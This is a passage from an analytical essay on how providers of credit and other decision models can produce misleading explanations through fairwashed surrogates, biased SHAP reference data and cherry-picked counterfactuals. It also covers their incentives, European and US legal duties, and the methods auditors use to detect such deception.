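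Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) searched for such rules automatically. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions and chose the surrogate with the highest fidelity among those that at least halved this difference.

| Dataset | Model's difference | Surrogate's difference | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (men and women) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
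| Recidivism (Black and white defendants) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing program ranked gender as the second most important feature in the income model but the least important in its surrogate. The recidivism surrogate would be less convincing to anyone who checked it, because it was wrong about a quarter of the defendants.

They also found a separate explanation for each of the 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected. Each explanation was a rule list that gave the same result as the model for that woman and showed no unfairness among people similar to her. Fidelity was easy to achieve here because each list had to agree with the model about only one person.

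In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues extended the experiments to four tabular datasets of about 6,000 to 49,000 people each. Surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness still had a fidelity of more than 92 per cent on income data, 96 on bank marketing, 81 on COMPAS and 90 on credit card defaults. The credit card result is less impressive because those models' unfairness was at most 0.04 to begin with.

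These surrogates worked about as well on new people from the same datasets, so testing them on a second group would rarely expose the deception. They often worked for other models too. One surrogate matched 95 per cent of a neural network's predictions and between 93 and 95 per cent of those of three other models. This is unsurprising for models trained on the same data, but it means a provider could sometimes keep a misleading explanation after replacing the model.

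A surrogate with high fidelity can therefore still mislead. An auditor who has the model's decisions, which are needed to compute fidelity anyway, and knows each person's group can measure unfairness directly by comparing approval rates between groups. The surrogate is most dangerous when the auditor has to take the provider's fidelity figure on trust or does not know who belongs to which group.

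Another possible check is to compute fidelity separately for smaller groups. In the example with 900 men and 100 women, the surrogate is right about every man but wrong about 20 per cent of the women. Aïvodji and colleagues (2021) suggest that such a gap might reveal fairwashing, but they did not test this. They measured how widely unfairness varies among surrogates with similar fidelity. If some look fair and others do not, a fair-looking surrogate is poor evidence that the model is fair.

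### Altered data and altered scores

The provider often supplies SHAP's reference data. If a bank approves everyone in one ethnic group and refuses everyone in the other, a refused applicant's SHAP score for ethnicity is minus the share of approved people in that data. If half the reference data comes from the approved group, as in the population, the score is −0.5. If the provider picks a sample in which only a tenth does, the score shrinks to −0.1, although the model and the SHAP calculation haven't changed. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge et al., 2023) studies this kind of deliberate sampling.

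The safest defence is for the auditor to draw the reference data. Otherwise, the auditor can partly check the data by using the sum of the scores to work out the average output in it. Here that average is 0.1, far below the bank's overall approval rate of 0.5. A small distortion would pass this check. A random sample of 200 people would usually contain between 43 and 57 per cent from the approved group, so a provider could shrink the score to about −0.43 without attracting attention.

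Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, interfere later, after the model has produced its scores. They reassign some scores to different people so that the two groups' results look more alike, without changing the overall list of scores. On records of 520 diabetes patients, this reduced the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 0.47 to almost 0 with some settings, but only to 0.42 with others. SHAP's score for gender fell to almost 0.

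Khan and Khan state that their method consistently moved fairness measures towards their ideal values, but their results for 1,000 German loan applicants do not support this. The difference between men and women was −0.06 at the start, and five of the six settings widened it, to as much as −0.14.

The effect of reassigned scores also depends on how the bank uses them. If the bank bases its decisions on them, the decisions have changed, and a low SHAP score for gender may correctly describe the new decisions. If the bank shows them only to the auditor, they will not match the decisions in its letters to applicants, which the auditor can ask to see.

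## Why would an explainer hide relevant information?

Techniques for making explanations misleading matter only if someone has a reason to use them. Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative if everyone involved wants the same result. A developer debugging a model gains nothing from a misleading explanation, and neither does a scientist looking for patterns in data. A company that builds a system to detect skin cancer also wants the doctors who use it to understand it. A setting is adversarial if the parties' interests conflict. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may want evidence to contest the refusal, and the bank knows anything it reveals could become that evidence.

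Many papers on explanation methods implicitly assume a cooperative setting, while the legal debate is mostly about adversarial ones, such as decisions about loans, jobs, university places and bail. A method's success in debugging is therefore weak evidence that it will help a refused applicant. When methods disagree, a developer can learn from the differences, but a bank can send the applicant whichever explanation is hardest to contest. Bordt and colleagues conclude that local post-hoc explanations are pointless or even harmful in adversarial settings.

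In many real settings, though, the interests of the explainer and the recipient partly align and partly conflict. A lender loses business by turning away people who would repay, so it has some reason to tell applicants how to qualify. Interests can conflict even in medicine. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, point out that a hospital may profit from an expensive treatment while an insurer prefers a cheap one, and either could choose explanations that favour its own interest.

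### What the provider can gain

The best-known motive is to avoid being challenged. A bank that favours one demographic group can tell a rejected applicant from another group that doubling their income would have secured the loan, which may be true, without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would also have secured it. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations, lets users choose which features an explanation may mention, so a provider that excludes gender will never report gender discrimination. The same motive can arise without discrimination. After a crash involving a self-driving car, for example, the manufacturer could choose an explanation that emphasises another driver's mistake over a design fault.

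Another motive is to protect business secrets. Barocas and colleagues list this among the reasons companies like short explanations, which let them justify a decision without publishing the model. *A Game-theoretic Understanding of Repeated Explanations in ML Models* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that cannot tell honest users from those who want to extract private information about its model. The service estimates how likely a user is to be honest, adds noise to its explanations accordingly, and eventually blocks users it distrusts. Honest users may therefore also get deliberately noisy explanations.

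Lenders also worry about gaming, in which an applicant changes a feature without changing what the lender wants to measure. Suppose a lender treats a high bank balance as a sign of regular saving. An applicant who learns the required balance could borrow the money from a friend for a day. If many people did this, the balance would no longer help the lender predict who will repay, and regular savers would lose an advantage. Secrecy can therefore protect honest applicants as well as the lender. An outsider will find it hard to tell this motive from the wish to avoid a challenge, because both lead the lender to leave out the same facts.

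Finally, providers can use explanations to steer people. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender may advise applicants on how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most. Suppose an applicant could get a loan at 9 per cent by earning £3,000 more, or at 5 per cent by paying off a debt. On a £10,000 loan, the higher rate brings the lender about £400 more in the first year, so the lender has a reason to mention only the salary. Goethals and colleagues describe an employer that tells a rejected candidate to learn the programming language Python and shows an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation.

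Steering can also keep unwanted people away. In another of Goethals and colleagues' scenarios, a company gives the applicants it prefers advice that is easy to follow, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and tells the others to double their income. The company can do this without altering its model, so an auditor who examined only the model's decisions would miss it. An organisation could also use explanations to promote its political views. If a model predicts how well immigrants will integrate, a group that wants stricter language tests could publicise the effect of language skills and leave out the effect of government support.

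These scenarios are hypothetical and do not show how often providers act this way. Even a well-meaning provider has to leave something out, because a list of every feature in a large model would overwhelm most applicants. To judge which facts would help a particular applicant, a lender would have to know about that person's health, family and plans, and collecting this information would invade their privacy. Barocas and colleagues therefore suggest that the law might impose a fiduciary duty on lenders, like the duty a lawyer owes a client, to choose explanations in the applicant's interest.

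### When silence gives the provider away

Economic theory offers one reason to expect honesty. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sceptical recipients can force a seller to disclose everything it knows. Suppose a regulator wants to know the gap between two groups' approval rates at each bank. The gap is equally likely to be 0, 10, 20 or 30 percentage points, and each bank knows its own. A bank can prove its gap or stay silent, and it wants the regulator to believe the gap is small.

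1. If every bank stayed silent, the regulator would assume the average gap of 15 points. Banks with gaps of 0 and 10 would do better by disclosing them.
2. The silent banks would then have gaps of 20 or 30, so the regulator would assume 25. A bank with a gap of 20 would now disclose it too.
3. Only banks with a gap of 30 would remain silent, and the regulator would know it.

For the argument to hold, the regulator must know that each bank has the information, and banks must be able to prove what they disclose, at no cost. The regulator must also know what banks want it to believe, and must treat silence as bad news.

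Explanations often don't meet these conditions. For example, a bank may have to reveal business secrets to prove its gap. Suppose this is as bad for the bank as an 8-point increase in the regulator's estimate. Disclosing a gap of 20 would then be as bad as an estimate of 28, so the bank prefers to stay silent and let the regulator assume 25. As a result, banks with gaps of 20 and 30 both stay silent.

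A bank may also not know its own gap. Suppose half of the banks have never measured theirs, and the regulator cannot tell which half. A bank that knows its gap is 20 or 30 points can then stay silent and pass for one that doesn't know. The average gap of all the silent banks is only about 18 points, so disclosing a gap of 20 or 30 would make a bank look worse than staying silent, and it has no reason to disclose.

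The most serious difficulty is that an applicant cannot tell when a bank is withholding relevant information. If the bank refuses to state its gap, the applicant can see that something is missing, but a letter that gives four reasons for rejecting an application looks complete. If the model uses 100 features, the letter has to leave out at least 96, and the omission of ethnicity looks no different from the omission of the other 95, so even a sceptical applicant would not know which omission to object to. The applicant also cannot easily check whether the four reasons are the real ones, because one decision can have many defensible explanations.

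### Persuading a sceptical auditor

A provider can influence a sceptical auditor even without withholding any results, by choosing the test that produces them. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this possibility in 2011 and called it Bayesian persuasion. Suppose 30 per cent of models are fair, and an auditor passes any model that is at least 50 per cent likely to be fair. Without further information, the auditor fails every model. A perfect test would lead the auditor to pass 30 per cent of them. The provider instead adopts an explanation procedure that clears every fair model and 3/7 of the unfair ones. Out of 100 models, the results are:

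| | Cleared | Not cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair models | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Unfair models | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A cleared model is exactly 50 per cent likely to be fair, so the auditor passes it. The provider gets 60 models passed, twice as many as with a perfect test. No other procedure could get more models passed, because at least half of the passed models must be fair and only 30 fair models exist.

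The auditor knows exactly how the procedure works and draws the right conclusion from each result, but makes no more right decisions than without it. Failing all 100 models would have been the right decision for the 70 unfair ones. With the procedure, the auditor correctly passes 30 fair models and correctly fails 40 unfair ones, again 70 right decisions. A stricter auditor reduces the provider's advantage but does not remove it. If the auditor required a 75 per cent chance of fairness to pass a model, the provider's best procedure would clear only 1/7 of the unfair models, and 40 models would pass in total.

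An explanation method that reveals a protected feature only when its effect is large could work like this procedure, but the provider must commit to the method before seeing the result. A provider that could choose a method separately for each model would look for one that cleared its unfair models too. An auditor then couldn't tell from a model being cleared whether it was fair, and an auditor who realised this would fail every model.

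Publishing the method is therefore only a partial safeguard. Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and Goethals and colleagues want regulators to demand the method and its settings as a short-term measure. Such rules would make it harder to pick a convenient explanation for each case, but a provider could still publish a method that misses many unfair models. In the longer term, Goethals and colleagues propose that governments consult the people affected and then agree on which method to use in which situation, which would take the choice away from the provider.

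### Explanations that do no harm

Other researchers ask what rules would make a self-interested provider's explanations more useful. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) consider a car insurer that wants to keep its pricing model private because competitors could copy it. Customers may act on the insurer's explanation to lower their premiums. Suppose that explanation is a simplified model in which a tracking device cuts the premium by £200. The device costs £120, so a customer buys it, but the premium falls by £80 and the customer loses £40.

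Let g be the real pricing model, f the simplified one and x₀ the customer's current data. Vo and colleagues proved that f can be safe for customers, whatever their costs, only if

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

for every change from x₀ to x that lowers the real premium. In other words, the simplified model must never overstate a saving. LIME and SHAP do not guarantee this.

The insurer can avoid the problem by recommending a particular change and stating the premium that would result. The customer can then see that the change would save £80 but cost £120, and decline. Vo and colleagues simulated 100 customers, each with a single feature to change. Explanations from LIME led 95 per cent of them to make changes that left them worse off. A Taylor approximation, which describes the model by its slope and curvature at one point, led 49 per cent to do so. Recommendations harmed nobody, even when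 generated at random, but this was guaranteed because the simulated customers always rejected a recommendation that would cost more than it saved.

Avoiding harm is a low standard, because a recommendation can meet it while hiding a much better option. Suppose a free change to the policy would save the customer £150, but the insurer recommends only one that costs £70 and saves £80. The customer gains £10 instead of £150. A company can also choose recommendations that serve its own goals. On German credit data, Vo and colleagues trained a model together with its recommendations to make the model's predictions as accurate as possible. The F1 score rose to 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 when the recommendations followed a fixed rule. The lender benefits from the more accurate predictions, but applicants are assured only that they will not be worse off.

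Even this assurance fails if the company changes its model before the customer acts. Barocas and colleagues describe a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If a bank told an applicant that an income of £45,000 would qualify them for a loan, it would have to lend to them once they earned that much, even if it had since retrained the model.

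### Paying for reasons

People also leave out reasons simply because giving them takes effort. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, study how to pay experts who estimate the probability of an event one after another. Each expert can add reasons, which help later experts to see what evidence the forecast already includes. An expert who changes the forecast from p to q earns

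a × ln(q/p) if the event happens, and

a × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not,

where a sets the size of the payments. Suppose the forecast is 50 per cent and an expert has evidence that the right figure is 80 per cent. By reporting 80 per cent, the expert can expect to earn

a × (0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.19a

If everyone trusts the expert's forecast, the expert is paid the same with or without reasons, and so has no incentive to write any. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by ignoring every forecast that comes without reasons. If writing them costs the expert the equivalent of £20, *a* has to be more than about £104.

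They proved that experts who trust one another's reports then do best by giving reasons and reporting their true estimates. The incentive to give true reasons is weaker, because any reasons consistent with the 80 per cent figure earn the same payment. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying each expert for the accuracy of later forecasts, which false reasons would reduce.

Explanations of credit decisions raise a similar problem. A rule that made refusals invalid without a list of reasons would get lenders to write lists, but it would not by itself give them an incentive to make the lists true. The remedy for experts is also hard to apply to lending, because it relies on forecasters eventually learning whether the event happened, and an applicant may never learn the bank's real reasons.

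### The right to challenge

Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, study what an applicant can achieve by asking further questions. In their example, a woman earning €50,000 asks why a bank refused her a loan. The bank answers that she would have got it if she earned €100,000. This is true, but a man with her salary would also have got the loan, which the bank would rather not reveal. They require a fair explanation to reveal every such prejudicial factor. They treat the conversation as a game and calculate how long she may need to get a fair explanation from an uncooperative bank.

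- If she can only ask for another explanation, the bank can keep offering irrelevant ones. With 20 yes/no features, there are 1,350 ways to change up to three of them, and she may have to go through them all. In the worst case, the number of explanations grows exponentially.
- If she can also ask what a particular change would do, she can direct the search. The task is still as hard as a class of search problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.
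- If she can challenge the bank by claiming that her salary should have been enough, the bank has to correct the claim or say what is missing. The number of rounds then grows only in proportion to the number of explanations she needs.

Challenges work so well in this game because the rules require the bank to answer them truthfully and helpfully. A real bank would need outside pressure to do so. The result is still useful to lawmakers because it suggests that requiring a bank to answer an applicant's specific objection is much more valuable than requiring it to give more explanations of its own choosing.

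### Do people notice what is missing?

Whether scepticism protects recipients depends on whether they are sceptical. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with law students who knew something about bail decisions. They first asked 47 students which facts a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted past jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but not jail terms or missed court dates, and three explanations that each matched more than 97 per cent of its decisions.

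Forty-one of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and were asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Shown to the student | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | included | left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four | included | included | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | left out | left out | 70% |
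| Explanation with only the desired features | left out | included | 88% |

About ten students saw each version, so 9.1 per cent probably represents one person, and the difference between 70 and 88 per cent could easily be chance. The contrast between the top two rows and the bottom two is much too large to be chance. Nearly all the students who saw race and gender in the model's rules rejected it, so they were not careless. But most who saw an explanation without these features took it as a sign that the model did not use them, even though Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

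Another six students could explore the model by asking how it treated particular groups, and only one of them trusted it. Six students are too few to prove much, but the result fits Asher and colleagues' argument for letting recipients choose the questions.

A provider may be able to win support for a model with true but irrelevant information, without naming the wrong features. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed people such information. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 per cent of the time because most people in the data had passed. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

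Researchers divided 83 people into three groups and had each person judge whether eight candidates would pass an exam. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had developed the model. Another also saw accuracy figures. The last group saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates. These profiles gave the candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

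People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the other two groups. They also gave it a trust score of 25.3, against 16.8 from the group that saw least. The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker. Of four questions about it, only the one on race showed a significant difference. The group that saw least rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the other two groups rated it at 4.8. Even in the group that saw least, only 12 of 28 people reported a problem with race or gender. Nobody in any group worked out how the model made its predictions.

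Better explanations can reduce trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five ways of displaying explanations of biased models, including LIME, SHAP and anchors, on people without expert knowledge. The better participants understood a model, the more bias they saw in it and the less they trusted it. The link was causal, since trust changed as expected when the researchers made the displays easier or harder to understand. A provider that wants people to trust a biased model therefore has a reason to avoid clear explanations. If Correll and colleagues' result holds more widely, the provider also has a reason to add irrelevant detail.

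### What European law requires

Legal duties can give providers a reason to disclose information they would rather hide. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had used an automated assessment to rate her creditworthiness as insufficient.

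The Court decided that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

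The ruling weakens secrecy as an excuse, because a company can show its model to a judge without showing it to competitors. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a surrogate that reaches similar decisions on different grounds. But when an explanation describes how different data would have changed the result, the company can still choose which data to vary. The bank in Asher and colleagues' example could truthfully say that a higher salary would have changed the result, without mentioning gender.

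Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a compliance guide, the right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation. A bank that buys its model from another company therefore needs a contract that secures the necessary information, or it may be unable to answer an applicant's request.

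It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes the postponed rules as obligations for providers and deployers, and says the delay gives the EU time to publish standards for meeting them. The new date is fixed and, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaces a proposal to make it depend on when the preparations were ready.

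Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from most of those obligations, and National Law Review does not mention it. It may have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, or it may have no practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply, because it covers only decisions based on those systems. A refused applicant can therefore rely more safely on the GDPR until 2 December 2027.

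### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require specific reasons for refusing credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately entitles consumers to a list of "key factors". According to Barocas and colleagues in 2019 and Shanklin and colleagues in 2026, lenders must give the actual reasons and omit no principal one. Notices usually give no more than four reasons, though Regulation B sets no strict limit. The regulation's sample form offers phrases such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

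The rules require little detail about each reason. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time. For most features, people can guess which direction would help, but Barocas and colleagues point out that a model might score people who have been in their job for two to four years higher than those who have stayed for five or more. Someone who reads "length of employment" in a notice from a lender using that model could not tell whether to stay in the job or leave it.

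The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. A lender whose model relied on an applicant's sex therefore could not fulfill its duty to give the actual reasons without admitting that it broke the Act. If it discovered this but was dishonest enough to keep using the model, it would have more reason to hide this factor than any other. Applicants are unlikely to expose it without access to the model or to other people's decisions.

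## Can an outside auditor detect a misleading explanation?

What an outside auditor can prove depends mainly on whether the auditor can obtain a lender's model, its decisions about other people, or both. At the least, an auditor can collect the decisions and explanations that applicants have received.

### A single explanation

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a dishonest provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. They proved that someone with one decision and one explanation cannot detect such a lie. The provider can proceed as follows:

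1. Make the decision with the real, discriminatory model.
2. Find a second model that uses only permitted features and gives this person the same decision.
3. Explain the second model.

A person can check only whether the explanation fits their data and the decision, and a misleading explanation can fit both. The provider can easily find a model that supports such an explanation, because half of all possible yes/no models that use only permitted features give this person the required decision. If the real model is a decision tree, the provider can delete every question about a forbidden feature and keep the branch that this person took.

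Suppose a bank requires an income of £30,000 from men and £50,000 from women. It tells a woman earning £40,000 that she needed £50,000, and tells a man earning £40,000 that he qualified because he earns more than £30,000. Neither explanation mentions sex, and neither looks wrong by itself. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the two explanations.

Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they have the same permitted features but get different decisions. A model has such a pair if and only if its decisions depend on a forbidden feature. Finding one pair therefore proves discrimination, but an auditor who finds none cannot rule it out without trying every combination of features.

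To estimate how long a search would take, they trained 30 neural networks on German credit data and treated four features as forbidden. They then swapped these features among 50 real profiles.

| Features swapped | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 |
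| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

(The last column is ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p), where p is the share of decisions that changed. Le Merrer and Trédan print larger numbers, which correspond to a 99.9 per cent chance.)

They take these results as evidence that detection is hard. It is hard for an applicant, especially if the company limits how many applications one person can submit, but a regulator could submit a few hundred test applications. The regulator would not need explanations, because this test compares only decisions.

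Explanations can contradict one another only if they include claims about other people. "The bank requires an income of £50,000" is incompatible with a loan to someone earning £40,000. A SHAP score of −0.3 for income is much harder to contradict because it doesn't describe how the bank treats anyone else.

### Pooling many explanations

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked how many explanations an auditor would need to check whether they match the model. Their auditor receives the data, decisions and explanations of n randomly drawn people, but cannot choose whom to ask about. Each explanation consists of a region around a person and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there. Anchors have this form, and one can read gradients and LIME in the same way. Two quantities describe how good the explanations are:

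- The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision.
- The explainability loss is the share of people whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, where γ is an error rate that the auditor chooses.

An auditor estimating the explainability loss can test an explanation only on people who fall inside its region. If a region contains one person in a million and the auditor has data on 10,000 people, there is only a 1 per cent chance that any of them falls inside it.

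Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region, and let ε be the error that the auditor will accept in the estimate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that for every auditing method there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

n ≤ 1 / (2592 × λ^(1 − 8ε))

The theorem requires ε to be below 1/48, γ below 1/3 and λ below ε². It also excludes some unusual populations, such as those in which every feature takes only a few values.

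The number of people grows quickly with the number of features, because each extra condition makes a region smaller. Suppose every region restricts each feature to a range that holds half of the population, and the features are independent. With d features, λ is then 1/2ᵈ. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Features | Share of people in a region | Not enough people for a reliable audit |
|---|---|---|
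| 20 | one in a million | 130 |
| 30 | one in a billion | 78,000 |
| 40 | one in a trillion | 46 million |

These are worst-case minimums, and the number actually required may be much higher. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe an auditing method that always works, but the number of people it needs grows in proportion to 1/λ, so with 20 features it would need millions.

They also give an example in which accurate explanations have to be this narrow. The data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that separates the labels with a straight boundary either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth of the population. The example is artificial,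 but it shows how a curved boundary can force a choice between accuracy and a region wide enough to check.

Groups of users can sometimes audit explanations by pooling them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that this is never possible, but they also accept that auditors can check anchors when the data has few features. An anchor that covers 5 per cent of applicants applies to about 500 people out of 10,000, which is enough to check a claimed precision of 95 per cent to within about two percentage points. Their theorem does not cover SHAP, whose explanations specify neither a region nor a rule.

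The problem largely disappears if the auditor can run the model on inputs of their choice. If the rule is wrong for at least 1 per cent of cases inside the region, an auditor who creates 300 applicants there has a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. The applicants must be realistic, though, because a model can treat artificial inputs differently. *XAudit* (2022) found that honest explanations can reduce the number of queries such an audit needs, by an amount that varies greatly with the explanation method, but left incorrect explanations for later work.

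### Checking the provider's procedure

An auditor may also be able to see how the provider produced its explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines what an auditor can learn from this access. It defines cherry-picking for a provider that has a set of models, a set of explanation methods and a rule for ranking the results. The provider cherry-picks if it reports any counterfactual other than the top-ranked one.

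In their example, a bank refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary job. The bank finds five changes that would have led to approval:

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| e2 | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| e3 | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
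| e4 | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The bank's rule is to report the counterfactual that changes the fewest features. That is e1, which would reveal that gender matters, so the bank reports e3 instead. When an auditor asks about the rule, the bank says it reports the counterfactual at the shortest distance, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. e3 ranks first under that rule, and both rules are in common use, so the auditor has no reason to be suspicious.

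Hinns and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts income from census data. The provider secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the model, the code and the random seeds, and could reproduce all the candidate counterfactuals, which came from ten runs of the program DiCE for each person. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, the auditor exposed the deception by finding closer ones. The deception was harder to detect when the provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, because many candidates tied on that measure. The auditor then found no discrepancies among the first 10 people and only 8 among the first 100. At that rate, an audit of 10 randomly chosen people would find nothing 43 per cent of the time, while an audit of 36 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least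 one discrepancy.

Quality scores are a poor substitute for rerunning the procedure. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, averaging each run over the same 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could change any except the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so it looked better. DiCE tries random changes and stops at the first that works, so luck can outweigh the effect of the restriction.

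An auditor who reproduces every reported explanation still cannot tell whether the provider tried other seeds or methods first and discarded the results. An auditor who has only the explanations can do very little unless the provider has said what type of model it uses. For example, if a bank says its model is a weighted sum of features but tells men to earn more and women to earn less, at least one of its statements is false.

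An auditor who has the model can test whether gender affects a decision without working out which counterfactual should have ranked first. The table shows that the bank would lend to a 30-year-old man with a temporary job and an income of €28,000. The auditor can enter the same details for a woman, and if the model rejects her, gender made the difference.

### Detecting a fairwashed surrogate

When a provider shows an auditor a surrogate in place of its model, the surrogate may look fairer than the model even if the provider is honest. Suppose a bank's model approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and the surrogate reproduces 90 per cent of its approvals and 90 per cent of its refusals in each group. The surrogate then approves 58 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16.

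Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, derived a formula for this effect when the surrogate's error rates are the same in both groups:

reduction in the gap = model's gap × (1 + F − T)

T is the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate reproduces, and F is the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate turns into approvals. In the example, the reduction is 20 × (1 + 0.1 − 0.9) = 4 points. An auditor therefore cannot infer deceit just because a surrogate has a smaller gap than its model.

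Deliberate fairwashing tends to produce different errors in each group. The surrogate in the earlier example refuses 10 of the 60 men the model approved and approves 10 of the 60 women the model refused. T is therefore 83 per cent for men and 100 per cent for women, while F is 0 for men and 17 per cent for women. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues used this pattern to build FRAUD-Detect, a test that combines the differences in T and F between the groups into a single number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a chosen threshold. The auditor needs the applicants' data, their groups, the model's decisions and a way to run the surrogate, but not the model itself.

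In one test on COMPAS data, halving the gap shown by a decision tree quadrupled the test statistic. But a provider who knows about the test can try to stay below its threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the provider could hide a gap of 0.214 completely. With a threshold of 0.1, it could reduce the gap shown only to 0.107, which still hides half. An even lower threshold would limit deception further but could cause more false alarms, because honest surrogates also make slightly different errors in each group.

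The model's own approval rates would show the gap without the surrogate, so FRAUD-Detect is mainly useful for gathering evidence that the provider tried to mislead.

### Proofs that the provider followed the procedure

Providers often refuse to show their models because they are trade secrets. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use cryptography to check an explanation without revealing the model. Their system has two parts. A commitment is a short code that the bank computes from the model's weights and publishes. The code does not reveal the weights, and the bank cannot later find other weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof then convinces the customer that the bank carried out a calculation correctly on its secret weights. The procedure is:

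1. The bank publishes commitments to its model and to a secret random number. It also publishes or commits to the settings for LIME, such as the size of the neighbourhood.
2. The customer sends their data and a random number of their own.
3. The bank uses the sum of the two random numbers to generate the artificial inputs that LIME needs. It returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitments.

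If everyone uses the same published code, the bank cannot invent a separate model for each person, which is how Le Merrer and Trédan's attack works. It also cannot rerun LIME with different random inputs until it gets an explanation it likes, because the customer supplies part of the random number.

The proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and its size was about 13 kilobytes. These figures are for very small neural networks, with two layers of 16 units, and for LIME with 300 artificial inputs. Converting the networks to a form that the proof software could handle reduced their accuracy by about 1 per cent. A variant that first searches for a nearby input with the opposite decision, and explains the model there, took almost five minutes per proof.

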